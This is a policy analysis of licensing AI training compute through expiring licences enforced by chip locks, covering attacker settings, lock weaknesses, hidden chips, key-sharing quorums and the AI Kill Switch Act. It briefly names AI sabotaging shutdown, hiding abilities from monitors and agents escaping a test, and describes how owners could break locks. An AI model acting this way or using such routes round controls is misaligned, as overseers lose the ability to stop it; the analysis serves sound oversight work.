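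A narrower licence might cover only the choice of model. Chips in large data centres would run only models that an authority had approved, but the operator could serve as many users as it liked, so the licence would hardly affect the chatbot. The authority would not have to read anyone's messages, but it would need a quick way to approve updates, and it would still miss harmful uses of an approved model.

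Barnett, by contrast, sees the difficulty of controlling use as a reason to control training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but one small cluster can run it. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even clusters of a few chips, and they could not easily confirm that everybody had deleted their copies. Preventing the training run is much easier. This is a good reason to keep a licence on training despite its gaps, if governments can still identify which runs to prevent.

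### Lower thresholds, limits on research and capability tests

The simplest response to erosion is to lower the threshold every year. At the threefold rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ in about two years. The extra paperwork might be manageable at first, because the lower threshold would cover about twice as many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

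Enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold efficiency gains a year, this would cut the cost of a fixed capability tenfold in about 1.7 years, so more people could afford to break the rule.

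Regulators also face pressure to raise their thresholds. The EU act allows its threshold to be changed but sets no formula for doing so, and in his earlier review Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. Hooker proposes automatically adjusting the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year. This would keep the number of regulated models steady, but models with a dangerous capability would no longer be regulated once the leading models were far enough ahead. Her method is therefore better for deciding where to send scarce inspectors than for containing a particular capability.

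Restricting research would address the cause of the erosion. A compute licence alone would do little to slow it, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, eight H100s perform 10²¹ FLOP in under four days, and no proposed licensing threshold is anywhere near that low.

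But half of the innovations may not provide half of the benefit. If the most important ones depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, researchers would need larger experiments to discover or confirm them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, makes the same point and reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled each year. A strict compute limit might therefore slow efficiency gains more than his count implies.

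Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are obeying limits on research. They include rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors in AI companies, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of their code. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so checking on them is conceivable. He guesses that a legal ban would reduce effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level.

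On the crude assumption that efficiency gains would slow in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent would extend the 2.1 years in the table to 21 years, and the 0.8 years to about eight. Scher calls his own figure speculative. The reduction would also matter much less if AI systems took over the research, because people can copy those systems and run small ones almost anywhere. Even a ban that worked would have a serious drawback, because governments would be deciding which ideas about software people may investigate, and anyone who already objects to licensing large computations will find this worse.

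Combining size with tests of capability costs less, and Heim and Koessler recommend it for regulation generally. A developer above the threshold would have to apply, and the authority would use the test results to decide how strict the conditions should be. Expiring licences fit this approach rather well. With 30-day licences, a 116-day training run would come up for renewal three times. The authority could test a saved copy of the model each time while the run continued, so it would not have to judge the whole run in advance from its size.

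Those tests could easily understate the danger, because a half-trained model has not yet had the reinforcement learning that may provide much of its final ability. Heim and Koessler say that evaluators should apply such enhancements themselves to reveal what a model can do, but that takes time and skilled staff, which governments are short of. A developer below the threshold would not have its models tested during training at all. The EU act partly covers this case. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the act also allows officials to classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks". A licensing law could likewise require a licence to deploy or further train any model that scored above a set level, whatever its size, although the model would already exist by then.

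## Would the chip lock hold, and would it cover enough chips?

An expiring licence has no effect on a chip whose owner has broken the lock, or on a chip that never had one. Protecting against one of these failures can make the other more likely, because the lock that could be installed on the most chips soonest is also the easiest to break.

### Three kinds of attacker

The likely attacker of a licensing lock is the chip's owner, who can work on the chip in private for months. Chip security usually protects owners from outsiders, and CNAS warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

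Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who wrote the CNAS report, distinguish three settings in which a lock might have to work. O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same scheme:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend even more and do not care who finds out.

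A cloud company that wants to avoid paperwork would fall in the minimal setting, and a government secretly cheating on a treaty would fall in the covert one. If that government left the treaty, the same chips would immediately be in the openly adversarial setting. A lock therefore has to withstand the worst setting it will face during the chip's working life. This standard is demanding for people who want licences to act as a brake, because their best argument for making chips stop by default concerns chips that no inspector can reach.

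### What the designers claim

Petrie accepts that his 2024 firmware lock is open to physical attack, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An attacker would need to unlock many chips, because ten are no use for frontier training. A software flaw is more worrying, since one discovery could work on every chip of the same type. If the manufacturer signed a faulty version of the firmware, owners who refused later updates could exploit the fault indefinitely. The firmware lock therefore seems adequate only in the minimally adversarial setting. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from about early 2026, takes roughly the same view, pairing firmware with the mildest setting, tamper-evident hardware with the covert one, and tamper-proof hardware with attacks by states.

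The FlexHEG enclosure, which surrounds the chip with sensors and can disable it, is meant to meet a much higher standard. The *flex HEGs memo* called for all the major powers to be confident that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating any such rules". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance, where the attacker may well be a state. But the designers do not yet claim they can meet that standard. Ansari quotes them as saying that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that reaching a high standard of physical protection "could take several years".

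Petrie's 2025 embedded design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project outside government with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. He considers it more ambitious to stop a state that openly tries to unlock its chips, because the state might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography or be involved in making the chips. The attacks he considers include reusing licences, running work through circuits that no security block controls, causing faults with voltage or lasers, physically editing the circuits, and extracting secrets.

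The thousands of separate blocks are a good defence against physical attacks. If an attack disabled 99 per cent of the blocks on a chip with 1,000 of them, ten would still work, and they might be enough to spoil the computation. Repetition doesn't protect against a mistake in the block's logic, because every copy would share it, so Petrie would mix several types of block.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals. His objection is only partly convincing. Some of those protections stop attackers from extracting a secret, and Petrie's main block contains no secret. Protection against induced faults would still need extra transistors, but even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100. Designing and checking the extra circuits would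 probably be a bigger burden.

Ansari also thinks a state would find it implausibly expensive to edit thousands of finished chips one by one. He worries more that a state could insert a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the existing defences against such tampering, finds that no single technique is sufficient, and recommends using several in layers.

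### What people have built and tested

Nearly all these claims rest on analysis. In his April 2026 review, Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured either the FlexHEG design or the embedded design, or tested them against physical attack. He rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" exist as working systems or functional prototypes, while "near-term" ones need only engineering. Those rated "requires R&D", including FlexHEG, have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

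| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Compute licensing | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
| Checking licences by remote attestation | Near-term with existing commercial security; requires R&D against states |
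| Approval of a training run by several parties' keys | Speculative |
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |

The parts that distinguish an expiring licence from an ordinary permit are therefore the least ready. Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

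*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that a prototype FlexHEG device was successfully demonstrated in November 2024. The same month, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, well below the $10 million to $100 million that Petrie and Aarne thought a working version would need. The post says that no FlexHEG projects were active by the time it was written, and attributes this to high costs and weak incentives to adopt the result. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were developing physical protection for AI hardware, but there was little public information about how secure their products were.

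Existing commercial security suggests how hard the task is. Intel's SGX creates a protected area inside a processor, and Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly broke into it. He also cites RAND's warning that the H100's security features, which Nvidia designed for cloud customers sharing a machine, do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. The comparison with SGX slightly overstates the risk to a lock that stores no secrets, since many of those break-ins were aimed at reading protected data. But SGX still shows that a large company can work on a security feature for years and leave flaws for outsiders to find.

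More testing by outsiders would help. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding security weaknesses in today's AI chips, and a government programme that pays people to attack new mechanisms before anyone relies on them. Petrie wants the testers to be independent of the chipmakers, who have an interest in keeping the lock cheap and avoiding disruption to customers.

### Settling for evidence of tampering

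Ansari argues that a breakable lock is enough against companies and well-funded private groups if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules. Against states, he would rely on tamper-evident hardware and inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips a promising and fairly feasible next step after firmware, with tamper-proof chips to follow in later generations.

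Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly unlocks 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at a declared site. If tampering always leaves a visible mark, an inspector who opens 30 chips at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one unlocked chip. A sample of that size is affordable, and the risk of being caught would probably deter the developer.

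Detection also depends on how often inspectors visit. The 10,000 unlocked chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors who came every six months would arrive before it ended. A developer that unlocked all 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days, between two visits. An openly adversarial owner can refuse to let the inspectors in.

Ansari's proposal is therefore sensible for an agreement that its members want to keep, and it requires much less engineering. But it loses part of the appeal of expiring licences, because stopping the run would again depend on people finding the violation and acting in time.

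### Hidden chips

In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks for governments: preventing prohibited uses of chips at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the first two to remain feasible even as dangerous work requires fewer chips. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. New chips come from a narrow supply chain, in which only three companies make the necessary high-bandwidth memory.

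Hidden chips, by contrast, are much harder to find once a site has fewer than about 10,000. A site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. If owners deliberately hide their chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice.

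Ownership records help narrow the search. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered, but 1 per cent of them in one place would make a cluster of 10,000.

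The paper acknowledges that the limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The paper also leaves out the legal and political obstacles to searching for them.

These findings suggest that a chip lock would be most useful in a hidden site, where it could stop a run that nobody knew about. In a monitored data centre, it mainly saves inspectors some work, since they could turn off the power themselves. If every new chip had a lock that held, investigators would mainly have to search for older chips and those made outside the scheme.

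### How fast locked chips could spread

The estimates of how long this would take vary a good deal, partly because they describe locks of different strengths.

| Version | Time to develop | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock (Petrie) | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version | Within 12 months of starting, at best, including chips already sold |
| Secure hardware on new chips (CNAS, as Ansari reports it) | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 more years |
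| Tamper-proof chips in major data centres (*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*) | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 more years |

The blog post starts with the CNAS report's figure of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips, then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024. That figure differs from the range in CNAS's own summary, probably because the two ranges are for attackers of different strength. CNAS also assumed that the leading chip companies would do the work, but so far they have not led efforts on tamper-proofing.

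If those companies started at the beginning of 2027 and kept to CNAS's estimate, secure chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari estimates that governments may lose their leverage over chip production between about 2032 and 2036, as manufacturing spreads to more countries and developers learn to train models at scattered sites. Both ranges are rough, but they leave little or no time to spare.

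Once all new chips had the lock, it could spread quickly, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. If the stock doubles every year and nobody retires an old chip, the old chips make up one-sixteenth of the total after four years, so 94 per cent has the lock. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. In general, if computing power doubles every d months, the unlocked share after t months is 2^(−t/d).

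| Years since all new chips had the lock | Share locked if the stock doubles yearly | Share of computing power locked if it doubles every ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% |

These percentages are encouraging, but they don't show the effect of delay. At the ten-month rate, unlocked computing power would grow to 3.5 times its present level if the lock took 18 months to develop, and to 28 times if it took four years. Four years after the lock was ready, 96 per cent of all computing power would have it in either case, but the slower programme would leave eight times as much computing power unlocked. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that the pool of chips without such mechanisms is growing, and therefore prefer methods that can also be added to existing chips.

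### Chips already sold

A licensing scheme can fail even if nearly all chips are locked, because one dangerous run needs only a tiny share of the world's supply. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted.

As training methods improve, old chips can also reach a given level of capability faster. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. The 10,000 old chips that need 290 days for the job now could then do it in less than four days, and 1,000 of them could do it in 36, despite being far behind the newest chips.

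Some of these chips will wear out, and data centres will replace others because newer models do more work for the same electricity. But anyone who wants chips without a lock would have good reason to buy the discarded ones and keep them running.

A firmware update is the only cheap way to lock a large share of existing chips quickly. Petrie would have governments compel owners to install it. If the law did not allow that, he would make the update a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, or perhaps of the warranty. This could work well on the large cloud companies, which are easy to identify and need new chips every year. It would put little pressure on owners who had acquired their chips secretly. The update would also provide only the weakest of the locks.

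The blog post describes stronger measures. Owners could add protective hardware to existing machines, though this is easier to defeat than protection built into the chip. Governments could concentrate on the largest data centres, where replacing all the computing capacity might take three to five years. They could also order owners to scrap every unlocked chip, though a government would probably have to be very frightened to do so. Replacing 20.2 million chips at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, although many are older and worth less.

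### Chips made outside the scheme

Once every manufacturer installs the lock, the stock of unlocked chips at least stops growing. But a country that makes its own chips and stays out of the scheme would add new unlocked ones every year. If such chips provided 10 per cent of all new computing power (an illustrative figure) and the world's computing power doubled every ten months, 13 per cent of it would be unlocked after four years instead of 4 per cent. The amount of unlocked computing power would be 3.7 times what it was when the scheme began.

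China is the most likely source of these chips, and experts disagree about how close its industry is to the frontier. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas such as advanced lithography. Another finds that some domestic chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, but it counts them by owner rather than manufacturer, so the figure can't resolve this disagreement.

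An American rule requiring a lock could also backfire. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival country's own industry, and a lock that foreign buyers distrusted might do the same.

If China joined an agreement, this would be much less of a problem. Inspectors could monitor its chip factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory that could make frontier AI chips. Without China's agreement, the lock could still hinder smugglers and restrain developers that depend on Western chips, but it could not slow AI development worldwide.

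### The argument against waiting

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain advanced AI if they later decide to. He describes 15 developments that could take this ability away and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He classes a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, because states could power down the chips instead and let rivals check that they stayed off. He judges that losing track of existing hardware would be difficult to reverse, and that progress in training methods would be almost impossible to reverse.

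By this account, selling millions of untracked chips is a more serious mistake than installing an imperfect lock. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett points out that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments might find out only after they had passed the limit. He therefore advises governments to act early by locating existing chips, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, and requiring new chips to confirm their location in order to work.

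Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and his case for urgency depends on how likely one thinks governments are to want to stop AI development. His argument about reversibility is persuasive even to someone unsure about that. Installing locks that are never used wastes some money, but a government that needs locks and doesn't have them may have to wait years. This assumes that an unused lock is harmless, which opponents of off-switches would dispute.

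Ansari shares the concern about time but warns governments not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built yet, because unenforceable rules would damage governments' credibility. He would fund the research first. CNAS offers a way to combine the two approaches, in which governments could require security features in powerful chips but leave them unused until needed. Designers would still have to test the hardware thoroughly before the first sale, because an update can fix a flaw in a chip's firmware but usually not one in its circuits.

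## Who issues the licence, and what happens when it lapses

The better the lock on a chip works, the more power the licence issuer has. If owners could not break the lock, the issuer could stop the computing of everyone who depended on those chips by not signing new licences, and any dispute would come after the machines had stopped.

The designers of these licences mostly leave the choice of issuer to others. Petrie puts the choice outside the scope of his 2025 paper and mentions only two possible issuers, domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. CNAS would also consider the manufacturer, and Aguirre would make the seller of the chips the default issuer.

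### Possible issuers

A national regulator can demand evidence from developers in its own country, and that country's legislators and courts can hold it to account. Foreign chip owners have no such recourse, and the regulator works for a government that may have favourites and enemies.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how abruptly a government can act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on a Friday evening, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government's side said a trusted partner had got past one model's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already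 knew about and other public models shared.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the probable legal basis in export law is plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way, and Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but an issuer of chip licences could have stopped the same models by not signing a licence, and Anthropic would have had no published standard to cite.

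The chip maker could start soonest, because it already signs the firmware and can identify its chips. However, it would be judging its own customers, some of whom design competing chips, so it could appear to refuse licences to hurt rivals or grant them to protect sales. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Nvidia as an example of why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Foreign buyers would also gain little independence, because the manufacturer's home government could order it to refuse them licences.

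A court-supervised body would protect owners best. A judge might have to approve each refusal, or review it within days. But if the chips stopped before the judge ruled, a favourable ruling would come too late for many owners. The body would therefore have to keep signing licences during the case, so chips would no longer stop by default in disputed cases.

A group of states could share the power to issue licences, so that no owner depended on a single foreign government. This is probably the only arrangement that rivals such as the United States and China would accept. However, it would be slow, and countries outside the group would still depend on those inside it.

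### Shared keys

Petrie and colleagues would let states share control through a quorum. The chip accepts a message only if *k* out of *n* authorised parties have signed it. Suppose three states hold one key each and a licence needs two signatures. Acting alone, no state can license its own dangerous run or stop another's chips. But if two states refuse to sign, every renewal fails, including renewals for hospitals in the third state.

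If *k* of *n* parties must approve a renewal, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making a licence harder to grant makes it easier to block, and vice versa.

| Rule | Signatures needed to renew | Refusals or lost keys that block renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring all three members to approve a licence (3 of 3) gives the most protection against a dangerous run. If the main concern is abuse of the off-switch, requiring only one approval (1 of 3) is better, although it lets any member license itself.

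A quorum can also make the system more dependable. If each signer has a 2 per cent chance of being unreachable on renewal day, and the failures are independent, a single issuer fails 2 per cent of the time. A system that needs any two of three signers fails 0.12 per cent of the time, while one that needs all three fails 5.9 per cent of the time. Political refusals are not independent, though, because two allied states may well refuse together.

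Under the FlexHEG proposal, each update can also change who may sign the next one and how many signatures it needs, so two of the three states could vote to remove the third. The founders could require all three signatures for a change of membership, but then the others could never replace a member that had lost its key.

Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every signing key would permanently disable the chips. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, strong physical security, and certified hardware modules that protect the keys while in use. A thief could sign unlimited licences, so Petrie also proposes a quorum and separate keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches, one stolen key would unlock only a tenth of the chips, but the issuer would have ten keys to guard, and every backup would give thieves another target.

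His embedded design makes it harder to recover from the theft of a signing key, because the issuer cannot replace a public key that is built into the circuit. A chip would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key for the rest of its working life, unless other blocks on the chip used different keys.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose licences last a week and each chip holds three in reserve. If the issuer stops renewing just after a chip has started a new licence, the chip can run for four more weeks. If the issuer stops just before that licence runs out, the chip can run for three. The table shows the same calculation for other terms, along with the work that 100,000 chips could do in the longest case, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

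| Licence term | Licences in reserve | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after renewals end | Work done in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | None | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 day | 3 | 3 days | 4 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 week | 0 | None | 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 week | 3 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 0 | None | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

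With weekly licences and three in reserve, the cluster could do nearly all of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run after the issuer had decided to stop it. Without the reserve, it could do at most a quarter of the run, but a computer failure at the issuer or a lost key would begin shutting down chips almost immediately.

Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough to restore communications, for example days, and that the issuer should plan to use satellite links or deliver storage devices by hand if the network fails. A licence lasting days seems short for an issuer whose users include hospitals, because a serious cyberattack can take weeks to repair. Stored licences would not always help, because if a chip with the embedded design restarted during an outage, it would stay off until the issuer recovered.

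Short terms also mean more work for operators. For sites cut off from outside networks, Petrie and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could then enter automatically every day without the risk of data leaving by the same path. This would not work for designs in which the chip must first send the issuer a random number.

A single licence term is unlikely to suit every owner, because a hospital may be less able than a developer to postpone its work. If the chips could reliably detect which kind of cluster they were in, it would make sense to give frontier clusters one-week licences with no reserve and small clusters one-year licences.

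### A permanent right to basic rules

A periodic licence could enforce FlexHEG's three-month deadline for firmware updates by specifying the oldest firmware version the secure processor may run. An owner could then ignore a new rule for at most three months.

Petrie and colleagues recognise that updates could keep adding restrictions that owners must accept to keep their chips running. They therefore suggest giving owners a permanent right to return to a basic limit on cluster size, whatever the signers later decide.

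The right would help a cloud company as well as a hospital. The company could no longer train a frontier model, but it could divide its machines into small clusters and keep serving many of its customers.

However, the issuer could not tighten the basic rule on chips already sold. Suppose the rule permits clusters of 1,000 chips, and training methods improve threefold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found. After five years, such a cluster could do what would take 243,000 of the same chips with today's methods. The signers could avoid this by keeping the power to change the basic rule, but then the rule would no longer protect owners from the signers.

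### Hospitals, cloud customers and allied states

Chips in a cloud data centre serve many customers. If the provider loses its licence because of one customer's training run, a hospital that rents other chips there could lose its service too, unless the issuer licenses small groups of chips separately.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise notes that in an emergency shutdown, disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a whole data centre, and that broader measures may disrupt more people. Software can be much more selective. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or AI agent, or a company's whole account.

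An expiry date gives some warning, but only to people who know it. Providers would have to tell customers when the licences on the machines they use run out, and the issuer would have to announce any refusal to renew well before that date. With a 90-day licence, the issuer could decide by day 60, leaving a customer such as a hospital 30 days to move its systems, but a weekly licence would leave hardly any time.

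If an appeal takes ten days and the licence lasts seven, the applicant's chips stop working before the decision. The issuer could sign a temporary licence for the period of the appeal, but 100,000 chips could perform another 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those ten days. A better compromise would be a temporary licence that lets the owner run existing models in small clusters but not continue the disputed training run.

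In an emergency, somebody must be able to sign a licence at any hour without waiting for two foreign governments. The issuer could keep a separate emergency key for hospitals and power companies, and the chips could reject any emergency licence that lasts longer than, say, 72 hours. Thieves would want that key, so the chips should also limit how many emergency licences they accept in a row.

Allied states would want a share of the power to issue licences. The June order to Anthropic made no exception for citizens of friendly countries, according to the company. If only the United States could sign licences, a German hospital with American chips would need American permission even in an emergency. If the United States and two allies each held a signature and any two were enough, the allies could renew licences over American objections, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States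 would agree.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system requiring government approval to train or release AI models could probably survive in American courts, but that Congress would have to pass a law creating it. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

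The First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them as text and discuss them. Mark and Scher think it probably does not cover a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a programmer challenged the licence he needed to publish his encryption software. The trial court treated software as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

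Mark and Scher treat hardware as entirely outside the First Amendment. If they are right, a compute licence would be easier to defend in court than secrecy rules for AI research, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But a developer could argue that stopping the machine also stops the speech people produce with it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a law can still violate the First Amendment when it regulates what people use to produce speech rather than the speech itself.

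They consider objections based on due process (the right to fair procedure) minor, but still advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. When a licence expires, much would depend on whether the holder had a right to renewal. If the law promised renewal to anyone who met published conditions, a refused applicant would have a strong claim to notice and a hearing. Letting officials refuse at their discretion would weaken that claim and increase the risk of favouritism.

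The US Administrative Procedure Act may be a bigger obstacle to a default stop. If a licence covers a continuing activity and its holder applies for renewal in time, the licence generally does not expire until the agency has decided. The computing could therefore continue for as long as the agency failed to answer. Congress would have to act to exempt compute licences from this rule, as it has done for export controls.

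Mark and Scher see the slow pace of agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approval rules. Commerce can avoid this delay by imposing a licence requirement directly on a named company, as the letter to Anthropic shows, but the company then loses the public consultation that makes rulemaking slow. Their analysis is useful, but Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the publisher's summary of the work, calls it a starting point and says the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. Scher's employer, MIRI, also wants strict limits on AI, so a sceptical lawyer might find more problems.

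### The kill-switch bill

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different way to stop dangerous AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred.

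The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

It applies to systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. It covers these systems only if the company also offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from the system in question in the previous year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial operators are exempt.

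Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. But a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day and might decide to pay while it fought the order in court, though its chips would still stop if they had no licence.

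The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to warn users where practicable. Officials writing the shutdown rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The bill sets no end date for an order.

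Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 26 November and that he wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Otherwise he would have to start again in the next one. The Associated Press expects Democrats to have a new chance to pass AI rules when they take control of Congress, but notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

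Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Arguably the agents were no longer in the test once they escaped from it, but Lieu and Moran should not leave this for a court to decide.

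In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen objected that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Lieu bill is fairly clear about who would use the switch, because it names the official. The criticism is much stronger on when a shutdown would be justified. The bill's minimum for deaths or damage applies to only one of the four kinds of incident, so a system that pursued an unintended goal could qualify even if it had harmed nobody.

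CSET's November analysis notes that the developer may not be the organisation that controls a particular switch. Officials must find out where an incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Blocking one user's access may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. The Lieu bill would send the order to the company that operates the AI system, but that company might not control the machines an escaped agent was using.

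The harshest critics see the kill switch itself as the danger, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). This objection is stronger against chip licences, because an attack on the only issuer could affect every licensed chip instead of one company's service.

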